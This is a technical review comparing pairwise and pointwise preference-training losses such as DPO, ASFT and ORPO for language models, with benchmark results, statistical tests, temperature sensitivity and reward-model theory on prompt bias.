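Results differed on Reddit post summarisation. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on the Reddit TL;DR dataset, then asked GPT-4o to compare the trained model's summaries of 500 posts with the dataset's reference summaries.

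| Method | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 178 | 24 | 298 | 35.6% |
| DPO | 456 | 5 | 39 | 91.2% |
| IPO | 457 | 2 | 41 | 91.4% |
| SimPO | 458 | 1 | 41 | 91.6% |
| ORPO | 451 | 3 | 46 | 90.2% |
| APO-Zero | 463 | 3 | 34 | 92.6% |
| NCA | 459 | 5 | 36 | 91.8% |
| Cal-DPO | 457 | 2 | 41 | 91.4% |
| ASFT | 436 | 5 | 59 | 87.2% |

Pairwise losses had no advantage here, and the pointwise APO-Zero came first. ASFT came last and was the only method to score below 90%. It won 20 fewer comparisons than DPO, a gap of about two standard errors if the two results are independent, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. It is hard to attribute ASFT's last place to scoring the answers separately, because at its best temperature on this task, 0.001, its loss is almost a comparison of the two answers.

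Gorbatovski and colleagues say that comparing the answers helps most on tasks of medium difficulty. Summarisation was easy enough for nearly every loss to do well, while the 3-billion-parameter model did poorly on general instructions whichever loss it was trained with.

### Mathematics without a judge

Mathematics problems have known answers, so no model has to judge the results. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on the mathematics part of UltraInteract, using about 78,000 examples for SFT and 53,000 preference pairs. They averaged accuracy over six tests, ranging from GSM8K's school problems to two years of the AIME, an American competition for strong students.

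They also used two other scores, each in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. One, from AlphaPO, raises the length-normalised probability to a power instead of taking its logarithm. The other, from a variant of DPO, is −β times the ratio of the answer's probability under the reference model to its probability under the trained model. The table groups all the losses by score. It has no pointwise loss for SimPO's score, the length-normalised log-probability.

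| Score | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7% | 29.0% | 32.8% | 30.8% |
| Log-ratio to the reference model (DPO and IPO; APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO) | 30.0–30.2% | 28.4–29.4% | 32.3–32.8% | 30.8–31.0% |
| Log-probability (SimPO) | 28.9% | – | 31.5% | – |
| Power of the probability (AlphaPO) | 29.5% | 29.2% | 31.6% | 29.2% |
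| Inverse probability ratio | 26.7% | 26.4% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

For every score tested in both versions, the pairwise version did better at both model sizes. The differences were small at 7 billion parameters and clearer at 14 billion. These matched comparisons are stronger evidence than the overall ranking of methods, because only the score's place in the loss changes.

DPO's average score across the five tests was 1.1 points higher than ASFT's with the smaller model and 2.0 points higher with the larger, 14-billion-parameter model. These averages understate the gap because they include AIME, where no model solved even 3% of the problems. Without AIME, DPO's lead with the larger model is 2.9 points.

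ASFT still raised the average mathematics score, from 22.2% after SFT to 29.0% with the smaller model and from 24.0% to 30.8% with the larger one. The weakness that Wang and colleagues noticed may therefore be partly due to UltraFeedback, which mostly contains general instructions, or to their settings.

Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged these results over four random seeds, and the standard deviations are mostly below half a point. They report a similar spread for the models before any fine-tuning, which suggests that the seeds affected how the models sampled their answers rather than training.

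### The permutation test

Models with 8 billion parameters averaged 27.7% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 when trained with the four pairwise losses and 22.6% when trained with the four pointwise losses, a difference of 5.1 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to assess whether such a difference could be due to chance.

The test supposes that the labels "pairwise" and "pointwise" have nothing to do with the scores. Any division of the eight methods into two groups of four would then be equally likely, and the number of such divisions is

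```
8! / (4! × 4!) = 70
```

The test computes the difference between the group averages for each of the 70 divisions. The p-value is the proportion of divisions with a difference at least as large as the real one, which is 5.1 points. The real division puts the four highest scores in one group, so no other division can match it. The closest alternative swaps DPO with NCA and gives a difference of 3.3 points. The p-value is therefore 1/70, or about 0.014.

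With eight methods split into two groups of four, p can't be lower than 0.014, because the actual split always counts as one of the 70 possible splits. p takes this value whenever all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones, whether by a tenth of a point or by ten points. The table shows both the average lead of the pairwise losses and the p-value.

| Measure | Lead at 3B | p at 3B | Lead at 8B | p at 8B |
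|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.49 | 0.057 | 5.13 | 0.014 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 1.51 | 0.014 | 7.36 | 0.014 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.40 | 0.014 | 4.85 | 0.014 |
| MT-Bench | 0.01 | 0.443 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

On Arena-Hard, the result for the smaller model is as "significant" as that for the larger one, although the lead is less than a third as large. On MT-Bench at 3 billion parameters, 31 of the 70 divisions do at least as well as the real one, so there is no sign of a difference. The same test on the eight main losses in mathematics gives 3/70 (0.043) at 7 billion parameters and 1/70 (0.014) at 14 billion.

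The four results for each model size come from the same methods trained on the same data, so they are not independent confirmations. A common safeguard against chance findings is to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For the eight tests in the table, the threshold would be about 0.006, which no outcome could meet with only eight methods.

The test compares pointwise and pairwise losses as groups, so it cannot establish that ASFT in particular is worse than DPO. It also cannot identify what causes the difference between the groups, because the methods differ in other ways. For instance, two of the four pairwise losses need no reference model, while ASFT is the only pointwise loss that needs none. The matched comparisons in mathematics control for such differences better, and the size of ASFT's deficit at 8 billion parameters is better evidence about ASFT itself.

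### Other data, larger models and safety

Both papers used fixed sets of answers that other models or people had already written. Some developers instead sample new answers from the model during training and have them rated. Gorbatovski and colleagues say that their conclusions may not extend to that setting, where the rejected answers would include the model's own mistakes.

Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, and they used it only for mathematics. With Llama and Qwen, the advantage of the pairwise losses grew with model size, so that trend gives no reason to expect ASFT to catch up at larger scales. But they tested only two sizes in each family and found signs that the advantage disappears when a task is easy for the model, as UltraFeedback might be for a much larger one.

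Neither paper tested whether the models refuse harmful requests, admit uncertainty or tell the truth, though ASFT's closeness to SFT could matter most for these behaviors. Razin and colleagues found that DPO on pairs of similar refusals made two models refuse less often, and that adding an SFT loss on the chosen answers prevented the drop. The original ASFT loss consists of that SFT loss and a weak penalty on the rejected answer, so it might also prevent the drop. Repeating their experiment with ASFT would test this directly.

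## Does ASFT need a separate fine-tuning stage, and is its training stable?

Wang and colleagues claimed that ASFT can align a model "solely during the SFT stage", with no separate fine-tuning beforehand, and that it is robust to the choice of starting model even without a reference model. Their experiments tested neither claim, because they all started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned. They based the robustness claim on plots of the gradient. Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that ASFT does better after a separate SFT stage and that its results depend heavily on the temperature β.

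### One stage or two

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared one-stage and two-stage training using only UltraFeedback, so that the extra stage added no new data. They started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. In the one-stage runs, they trained it directly with the full ASFT or ORPO loss for one or two epochs, trying three learning rates and four values of λ from 0.1 to 1. In the two-stage runs, they first did one epoch of SFT on the chosen answers, then one epoch of preference training with either the full loss or the alignment term alone. Neither ASFT nor ORPO had a temperature parameter yet.

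| Starting model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT only | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| Base | Full ASFT loss | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| Base | Full ORPO loss | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| After SFT | Full ASFT loss | 11.4% | 7.5% |
| After SFT | Full ORPO loss | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| After SFT | ASFT alignment term | 16.4% | 10.6% |
| After SFT | ORPO alignment term | 24.1% | 15.3% |
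| After SFT | DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

One-stage ASFT more than doubled the SFT model's score on AlpacaEval 2, so a single stage teaches the model something about preferences. Splitting training into two stages and dropping the SFT term from the second added 1.9 points, just under two standard errors. The improvement was clearer on Arena-Hard, where the confidence intervals do not overlap. ORPO improved far more, by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, and matched DPO. ASFT remained 7 points behind DPO.

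The one-stage approach saved little or no training time here because it worked best with two epochs, the same total as the two-stage runs.

Adding an SFT stage before training with the full loss did not help. ASFT scored 11.4% with the extra stage and 14.5% when the same loss was applied directly to the base model. Learning rates may explain part of this drop, since the best rate was 7 × 10⁻⁷ after SFT and 6 × 10⁻⁶ from the base model. Dropping the SFT term from the second stage raised the score by 5.0 points for ASFT and 10.7 for ORPO.

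### Why the extra SFT term is redundant

ASFT's alignment term already contains the SFT loss on the chosen answer, so adding that loss again only reduces the relative weight of the penalty on the rejected answer. With λ = 1, the penalty has half the relative weight it would have without the added loss, and with λ = 0.1 it has only 9%. Among the one-stage runs, the best λ was 1, the largest value tested and ten times the value in the original ASFT experiments. This suggests that the original penalty was too weak.

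ORPO's alignment term barely changes when the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers fall together, so only the separate SFT term penalises such a fall, although Gorbatovski and colleagues say that the alignment term also contains the SFT loss. Yet removing the separate term improved ORPO twice as much as it improved ASFT. Once the model had been through SFT, continuing to train it directly to keep the chosen answers probable seems to have lowered its win rate.

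### How much fine-tuning data is enough

The separate fine-tuning stage can be short. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on seven fractions of UltraChat, from 1% (2,079 conversations) to 100% (207,865). They then trained all seven models and the base model with each of the eight preference losses, and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. With 5–10% of the conversations, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000, most methods reached at least 95% of their full-set score. These small amounts gave much better results than starting from the base model.

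The experiment also tests whether ASFT works well from a weak starting model. With 3% of the SFT data, ASFT beat the other three pointwise losses. It also beat ORPO and SimPO, though both overtook it with more data. DPO and IPO did better than ASFT. Wang and colleagues had criticised DPO for depending on good fine-tuning, so its better result with so little SFT data counts against their argument.

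ASFT's good result at 3% is only one data point. Gorbatovski and colleagues also reused the settings that had worked best with all of UltraChat, which may have suited some losses better than others when the starting model was weaker.

### Sensitivity to the temperature

Stable training can mean that results depend little on the settings, that good settings give similar scores, that the model stays close to its starting point, or that longer training does no harm. ASFT is least stable in the first sense.

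Tuning β raised ASFT's win rate on Reddit TL;DR by 43.4 points and its AlpacaEval 2 score at 8 billion parameters by 8.27 points. ORPO gained 7.0 and 3.46 points, respectively. Subtracting these gains from the best scores gives each loss's approximate score without a temperature (equivalent to β = 1).

| Test | SFT only | ASFT, β = 1 | ASFT, best β | ORPO, β = 1 | ORPO, best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
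| Reddit TL;DR | 35.6% | 43.8% | 87.2% | 83.2% | 90.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 10.3% | 12.6% | 20.8% | 24.8% | 28.3% |

Without the temperature, ASFT's alignment term improved the SFT model by only 8 points on summaries and 2 points on general instructions. Most of ASFT's success in the controlled comparison therefore depends on the temperature, which the original method does not have.

The best value is also hard to guess in advance:

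| Method | TL;DR, Llama 3B | UltraFeedback, Llama 3B | UltraFeedback, Llama 8B | UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASFT | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| ORPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The best β varied by a factor of 500 for ASFT, 700 for ORPO and 33 for DPO. This variation matters because a poor choice of β can hurt performance, and on TL;DR it halved ASFT's win rate. Wang and colleagues had already acknowledged that λ needs manual tuning and that they knew of no reliable way to set it. The two-stage version replaces λ with β, which also needs tuning.

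### Spread across good settings

For each loss, Gorbatovski and colleagues also calculated the standard deviation of the three best AlpacaEval 2 scores from the search over learning rates and temperatures.

| Method | Spread at 3B | Spread at 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| IPO | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| SimPO | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| ORPO | 0.55 | 2.28 |
| APO-Zero | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| NCA | 0.15 | 0.63 |
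| Cal-DPO | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| ASFT | 0.65 | 0.55 |

ASFT had the largest spread at 3 billion parameters and the second smallest at 8 billion. Neither result means much, because a single AlpacaEval 2 score has a standard error of about 0.5 points for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger. Only ORPO's spread at 8 billion is clearly larger than this error. The calculation also leaves out bad settings, which matter most to a developer who cannot run a long search.

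Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted every run's score against its learning rate divided by β. They say that losses with a reference model are generally more stable and less prone to losing quality than losses without one, although their best scores are no higher. They attribute this stability to the reference model but give no figures for the effect.

Either the reference model or length normalisation could explain the pattern in their comparison. All five losses that use a reference model sum log-probabilities over the whole answer, while the three without one (SimPO, ORPO and ASFT) average them over tokens.

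### Drift from the starting model

In DPO, a large β keeps the model close to its starting point. The gradient from a preference pair almost disappears once β times the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, each summed over the whole answer, reaches about 5. With β = 2, a gap of 2.5 is enough.

ASFT measures log-odds relative to a fixed probability of 0.5, wherever the model starts. With β = 2, its upward push becomes weak only when the chosen answer's log-odds reach about 2.5, a length-normalised probability of 0.92. If a 100-token answer starts at 0.4, its total log-probability has to rise by about 84 to get there. A large β therefore does not keep an ASFT model near its starting point. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that ASFT and ORPO runs with high β do not begin near a KL divergence of zero.

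Drift matters less if the model improves as it drifts. At a given KL divergence, the pairwise losses had an advantage with the 8-billion-parameter model, though the confidence intervals overlapped. They had no such advantage in the plots for TL;DR or for the 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback.

### When pushing answers down destroys a model

Research on unlearning shows what can happen when a loss keeps lowering the probability of unwanted text. Unlearning aims to make a model forget part of its training data, such as private information. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses SFT by lowering the log-probability of the unwanted text with a constant weight.

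In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark built from biographies of 200 invented authors. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all the biographies and then tried to make it forget some of them. When they targeted 1% of the authors, forgetting was best after six gradient steps and then deteriorated sharply. In longer runs, the model produced gibberish. Adding an ordinary supervised loss on the remaining authors did not prevent the decline.

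Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is the DPO loss without the chosen answer:

```
L_NPO  = −(2/β) · log σ( −β · log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] )

weight = 2 π_θᵝ / (π_θᵝ + π_refᵝ)
```

NPO's weight on the gradient that lowers an answer's probability starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable than under the reference model. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple logistic classifier, the parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. On TOFU, NPO combined with the supervised loss was the only method that could make the model forget 10% of the authors while largely preserving its other abilities.

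Apart from a constant factor, ASFT's penalty with a temperature has the same form as NPO's loss, with log-odds in place of the log-ratio. Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero. ASFT's penalty behaves similarly. The table shows the strength of the downward push as a percentage of its strength at p_l = 0.3.

| p_l | ASFT, β = 1 | ASFT, β = 0.1 | ASFT, β = 0.001 | Gradient ascent |
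|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 72% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 2.4% | 57% | 71% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 49% | 70% | 100% |

The original loss, with β = 1, almost stops pushing down the rejected answer's probability once that probability is low. With β = 0.001, the best value on TL;DR, the push levels off at about 70%. Tuning β made ASFT more effective partly by preventing the push from fading.

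The tuned version, which also raises the chosen answer's probability, did not collapse on TL;DR. It trained for one epoch at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, much less aggressively than the unlearning runs, which lasted ten epochs at 10⁻⁵.

Two other methods also limit how far preference training lowers the probability of rejected answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens this reduction only when a rejected answer is already very improbable, because lowering its probability further teaches the model little and can cause the squeezing effect. *SLIME* penalises extremely low probabilities for individual tokens of the rejected answer, since even a bad answer usually contains correct grammar and some sound reasoning. It also adds the negative log-probability of the chosen answer to its loss, as ASFT does.

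### Good rankings and bad writing

A model can get better at ranking answers while getting worse at writing them. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HH-RLHF using DPO with various values of β, then measured how often DPO's own score favoured the preferred reply in held-out pairs. This accuracy kept rising as the models moved further from the starting model, but the win rate of their replies, as judged by GPT-5.2, peaked and then fell.

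These curves compare runs with different settings rather than tracking one run over time. In a single well-tuned DPO run, the win rate fell only from 84.7% to 84.4%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about settings that allow too much drift than about training for too long.

He and colleagues blame the fixed dataset. As training changes the model, the text it writes becomes less like the answers in its training pairs, and improvements on those pairs no longer carry over to its own writing. This explanation would also apply to ASFT, which trains on the same kind of data, but they did not test ASFT.

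The proposed remedy, Ultra-DPO, also trains the model on its own newly generated answers, using DPO's log-ratio as the reward. With a weight of 0.03 on this extra term, the win rate reached 87.8%. With a weight of 0.05, it peaked at 86.9% and then fell to 54.9%, and with 0.1 it ended at 2.2%. The reward was a weak measure of the new answers' quality. When it was used to pick the better of two answers, its choice matched GPT-5.2's only 54–60% of the time.

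### Longer training

*ECHO* provides more direct evidence about training for too long. Its experiments extended training with several losses to three times the usual length and used a reward model to compare the results with each starting model. SimPO's win rate fell from 63% to 34% when training started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. DPO's win rate barely changed, from 68% to 66%, when training started from the base Llama-2-7B.

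*ECHO* explains the difference in stability by how large the gap between the two answers must be before each loss stops widening it. DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer, so with β = 0.1 an average gap of about 0.3 per token is enough. SimPO needed about 3 per token in this experiment. A similar loss with a much smaller β needed 42, and the model ended up repeating a single token. Adding a reference model to that loss did not prevent the collapse, which suggests that length normalisation and β matter more to stability than the reference model does.

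By the same reasoning, ASFT's downward push with β = 0.1 fades only when the rejected answer's log-odds approach −50. But ASFT has a protection that purely pairwise losses lack. In the collapsing runs, a shift in the model's internal state lowered the log-probabilities of both answers by 15 to 65 per token and hardly changed the gap, so the loss barely reacted. ASFT does react to such a fall, unless β is very small. Take p_w = 0.4 and p_l = 0.3, and let both log-odds fall by 20:

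| β | ASFT alignment term before | ASFT alignment term after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 20.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.37 | 2.28 |
| 0.001 | 1.3861 | 1.3862 |

The SFT term in the original ASFT loss should also help. In *ECHO*, Llama-2-7B trained on ranked responses to driving situations produced degenerate text in 96% of samples. Adding an SFT term on the best response reduced this to 2%, even with three times as much training, although the internal shift that caused the degeneration still developed.

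*ECHO* did not test ASFT, and Gorbatovski and colleagues trained their tuned version of it for only one epoch on preference data. It is unknown whether training would remain stable if run for longer, especially with a very small β.

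## Why might comparing answers work better than scoring them separately?

For some prompts every answer scores high, and for others every answer scores low. Gorbatovski and colleagues call this prompt-specific bias and suggest it explains why pairwise losses outperform pointwise ones on their 8-billion-parameter model. A pairwise loss ignores the score level that a prompt's answers share, while a pointwise loss also trains the model to change that level, which may use up capacity the model needs to tell good answers from bad ones. Their experiments fit this account but don't prove it. Studies that compare the two kinds of loss on reward models, a simpler setting, find that either can perform better.

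### Prompt bias

Code contains many predictable tokens, so a model might give length-normalised probabilities of 0.80 and 0.75 to the chosen and rejected answers to a programming question, but only 0.20 and 0.15 to the chosen and rejected answers to a request for a poem. The rejected program then scores far higher than the chosen poem, although nobody compared the two.

ASFT's alignment term uses a fixed cut-off at a probability of 0.5, so it treats both programs as chosen and both poems as rejected. Training can reduce this error by separating the two answers to each prompt, but also by lowering the probabilities of both programs and raising those of both poems. ORPO's alignment term improves only if the gap between the two answers to a prompt widens.

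Gorbatovski and colleagues define the bias of a prompt as the average score of its answers in the dataset. They suppose that changing this average competes with learning the harder comparisons. On easy tasks, the model has enough capacity to do both, so pairwise and pointwise losses should perform alike. They should also perform alike on very hard tasks, where the model cannot remove the bias. Pairwise losses should do better only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. This would explain why they did clearly better with the 8-billion-parameter model on general instructions, and why the differences were small or absent at 3 billion parameters.

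### The total score gradient

A short calculation shows which losses reward a shared shift. If both scores in a pair rise by a small amount ε, the loss changes by about ε times the sum of its two derivatives, which Gorbatovski and colleagues call the total score gradient:

```
G = ∂L/∂r_w + ∂L/∂r_l
```

A pairwise loss is a function φ of the difference r_w − r_l. Its derivative is φ′(r_w − r_l) with respect to r_w and −φ′(r_w − r_l) with respect to r_l, so G is zero for every pairwise loss, whatever the scores.

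For ASFT's alignment term, the calculation gives

```
L        = −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l)
∂L/∂r_w  = σ(r_w) − 1
∂L/∂r_l  = σ(r_l)
G        = σ(r_w) + σ(r_l) − 1
```

In the original ASFT loss, σ(r) is the answer's probability. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, the derivatives are −0.6 and 0.3, so their sum, G, is −0.3. The loss pushes the chosen answer's score up twice as hard as it pushes the rejected answer's score down, so the net push on the pair is upward. For the two programs, G is 0.55, a net push downward, and for the two poems it is −0.65, a net push upward. The net push is zero only when the two probabilities add up to 1.

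The same sensitivity helps ASFT resist likelihood displacement. As both probabilities approach zero, G approaches −1, the strongest upward push the formula allows, whereas for a pairwise loss G stays at zero however far they fall. If this hypothesis is right, the sensitivity that protects ASFT against falling probabilities also makes it worse at learning preferences.

Removing the shared level turns a pointwise loss into a pairwise one. If m is the average of the pair's two scores, subtracting it from both gives

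```
−log σ(r_w − m) − log σ(m − r_l) = −2 log σ( (r_w − r_l)/2 )
```

Jung and colleagues made a milder correction of the same kind by subtracting a running average from every score. Its success fits the idea that the overall level of the scores makes pointwise losses work less well, but a single average for the whole dataset cannot correct for differences between prompts.

### A simulation with very small networks

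Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training tiny networks on artificial data. Each of the 2,000 samples had a number between 0 and 1 as its "prompt" and two numbers as the qualities of its two answers. The researchers shifted each pair of qualities to average zero. In the biased version, they then added 0.9 to both qualities whenever the prompt was below 0.5. The higher-quality answer was almost always the chosen one.

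A biased prompt might have answers of quality 1.0 and 0.8, and an unbiased one answers of quality 0.4 and −0.4. A pairwise loss only requires the network to score the better answer to each prompt above the worse one. A pointwise loss requires it to reject the 0.8 answer and accept the 0.4 answer, which it can do only if it also takes the prompt into account.

The networks had one hidden layer of 1 to 8 units. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained them with two pairwise and four pointwise losses, tuned the learning rate for each combination, and averaged the results over 1,000 random seeds. They measured how often the network ranked a new pair correctly, and how much of the variation in its scores came from differences between prompts. For the second measure they used the intraclass correlation:

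```
ICC = 2 · (variance of the prompts' average scores) / (variance of all scores) − 1
```

If two prompts each have answers scoring 1 and −1, their averages are equal and the ICC is −1. If one prompt's answers score 5 and 3 and the other's score −3 and −5, the averages are 4 and −4. The variance of the averages is 16, the variance of all four scores is 17, and the ICC is 0.88. The gap within each pair is 2 in both cases, so a pairwise loss is the same in both.

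Without added bias, all the losses ranked pairs equally well at every network size. With bias, pointwise losses lowered the ICC more than pairwise losses did, and the gap was larger with three hidden units than with one. As predicted, the methods' accuracies overlapped with one unit, pairwise losses were more accurate with three, and the difference disappeared above four.

The simulation shows that prompt bias can produce such a pattern, but it only loosely matches language models. The network receives each answer's quality as an input, so even one hidden unit is enough in principle to rank every pair correctly, by giving better answers higher scores. The one-unit network therefore does not closely resemble a small language model given difficult instructions.

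### Prompt bias in real models

Gorbatovski and colleagues also computed the ICC for their best language model from each method. With Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, the ICC was higher for the pairwise losses, as the hypothesis predicts. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed on both UltraFeedback and Reddit summaries.

The result at 8 billion parameters confirms that pointwise training leaves less prompt bias, as the total score gradient gives reason to expect. The result does not show that removing the bias made the answers worse, and Gorbatovski and colleagues leave open whether removing it is beneficial.

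The results for tuned ASFT are hard to reconcile with the prompt-bias hypothesis. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.3, the net push on the pair is half as strong as the push on the chosen answer when β is 1, but only 6% as strong when β is 0.1, the best value for the 8-billion-parameter model. ASFT still came last at that setting, so prompt bias could explain the result only if this weak push did considerable damage.

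The other three pointwise losses, NCA, APO-Zero and Cal-DPO, score an answer by its log-ratio to the reference model, which is zero for every answer when training starts. These scores therefore have no prompt bias to remove at first, and the total score gradient is zero for all three losses. Bias can only develop later, as training shifts the scores for some prompts more than others. For these losses, the hypothesis has to be about resisting new bias, whereas the networks in the simulation learned from data that was biased from the start.

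Limited training time, rather than limited capacity, could also explain the gap. The 8-billion-parameter model has more than 100,000 parameters for each preference pair in UltraFeedback, but it was trained on each pair only once. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.99 and the rejected answer 0.90, the two are already well separated in log-odds. ORPO's alignment term then pushes each score with a strength of only 0.08, while ASFT's original term pushes the rejected score down with a strength of 0.90. Updates on such pairs could slow the learning of harder ones even in a model with ample capacity. Longer training would help distinguish the two explanations, because extra passes through the data add training time but no capacity.

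The account of easy, medium and hard tasks is also difficult to refute as it stands, because Gorbatovski and colleagues did not measure difficulty independently of the results. A small gap can therefore count as a sign of either an easy or a hard task. One testable prediction is that the gap on a given task should close once models are large enough. In their mathematics experiments, the gap was still growing between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

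### Learning rewards from numerical ratings

Reward models offer a cleaner comparison, because researchers can train the same scoring function with either kind of loss. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, considered data in which each prompt has several answers with numerical ratings. Value regression fits each rating separately, and value-difference regression fits the difference between two ratings for the same prompt:

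```
value regression:             average of [ f(x, y) − r ]²
value-difference regression:  average of [ (f(x, y₁) − f(x, y₂)) − (r₁ − r₂) ]²
```

In one analysis, the true reward is assumed to be f(x, y) + b(x). The model can learn f, but b, which acts as prompt bias, may be too complicated for it to represent. Because b depends only on the prompt, it cancels when the rewards of two answers to the same prompt are subtracted.

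When the model has a finite number of candidate functions to choose from, Lee and colleagues prove upper limits on the error in predicted differences between answers. Without constants and logarithmic factors, these are

```
value regression:             ε + (F² + F·R)/n + v/N
value-difference regression:  F²/n + (v + F·R)/N
```

Here n is the number of prompts, N the total number of ratings, v the variance of the noise in the ratings, R the largest possible rating and F the largest score any candidate gives. The term ε is the squared error of the best candidate at predicting the full reward, including b. More data shrinks every term except ε, which appears only in the limit for value regression. Comparing answers also divides the F·R term by N instead of n, so collecting more ratings per prompt reduces it.

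A looser upper limit does not prove that a method does worse, so Lee and colleagues also constructed a case in which value regression fails. Scaled so that ratings cannot exceed 16, the true rewards are:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 14 | 12 |
| Prompt 2 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose answer A is rated 14 and answer B 12 on one prompt, and A is rated 2 and B 0 on a second. A is better by 2 on both. Each prompt gets the same number of ratings, but A receives a quarter of them on the first prompt and three quarters on the second, so A's average rating is 5 and B's is 9. Suppose also that the model must give each answer the same score on both prompts, and can choose between scores of 2 for A and 0 for B, or 5 for A and 9 for B. Value regression chooses the second pair because its mean squared error is 27, compared with 72 for the first, and so it ranks the worse answer higher on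 both prompts. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions makes this mistake more certain.

Value-difference regression selects the correct function if at least one prompt has ratings for both answers. With 20 prompts and two ratings per prompt, the chance that none has ratings for both answers is below 1 in 10,000.

### When absolute ratings help

For linear models, Lee and colleagues found that neither method is always better. Comparing answers removes the error caused by b but discards information about absolute levels. That information matters when the dataset rarely contains both kinds of answer to the same prompt.

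A simulation with 200 prompts and eight rated answers per prompt demonstrated this. The answers fell into two groups, and the true reward depended on choosing the right group. The table shows the reward value regression lost by choosing worse answers, minus the reward value-difference regression lost the same way, so negative numbers favour value regression. The size of b is relative to the part of the reward that depends on the answer.

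| Share of answers from the rarer group | No b | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.081 | 0.249 |
| 10% | −0.001 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.059 | 0.198 |
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

If the rarer group never appears, comparisons within a prompt cannot reveal its value, and value regression does much better. If the group appears at all, value regression is only slightly better, and only when there is no b. A mixture of the two losses, with proportions chosen by how well the mixture predicted differences on held-out prompts, did nearly as well as the better method in every case except the 0% row.

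Lee and colleagues then tested both methods on real text. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and rated the answers with each of three existing reward models in turn. On 800 of the prompts, they trained a linear scorer that used the language model's internal representation of each answer. For each of the other 200 prompts, the scorer picked one of the 1,000 answers, and they measured how much lower its reward was than the best answer's.

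With at least 64 rated answers per training prompt, value-difference regression had a smaller shortfall for all three reward models. At 512 answers, the reductions were 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. With fewer than 64, it had no consistent advantage. A further test used the two kinds of loss to guide a search for solutions to 100 competition mathematics problems. With a linear scorer, the search solved 16 problems using the pairwise loss and 15 using the other. With a small neural network, it solved 13 and 10, respectively. Chance could easily produce these differences.

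Other comparisons of reward models do not favour pairwise losses either. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that its best regression model and its best Bradley-Terry model both scored about 93 out of 100 on RewardBench, within 0.3 points of each other. RewardBench tests whether a reward model ranks the better answer higher. Starting from the regression model and training it further as a Bradley-Terry model raised the score to 93.7, so ratings and pairwise preferences seem to complement each other.

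*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that classifiers, which judge each answer separately, generally did better than Bradley-Terry models on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. It also found that comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt. This is some evidence against the view that score levels across prompts are only a distraction, since comparisons across prompts depend on those levels.

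### From reward models to language models

The cancellation in Lee and colleagues' analysis also applies to preference training, but their bounds cover only squared errors on numerical ratings, so they do not show whether the same trade-offs hold for Bradley-Terry losses such as DPO's.

The bias in their failure case is in the ratings, and the model wrongly attributes it to the answers, whereas for ASFT the bias is in the model's own initial scores. Preference labels contain no such rating bias because every pair contributes one chosen and one rejected answer. The failure case also requires one kind of answer to receive most of its ratings on high-reward prompts, and labels balanced within each prompt cannot reproduce that imbalance. The results on real text don't transfer directly either, because the advantage became consistent only at 64 answers per prompt, and preference training normally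 uses two.

Reward models and language models differ most in how a shared shift affects them. Adding 5 to a reward model's scores for every answer to a prompt does not change which answer it ranks first, so this prompt bias is only a nuisance. But if a language model's log-probabilities for both answers in a pair fall by 5, other answers become more probable and the model writes different text. Comparing the two answers ignores this shared change, which may help the model learn preferences but still allow harmful displacement of probability to other answers.

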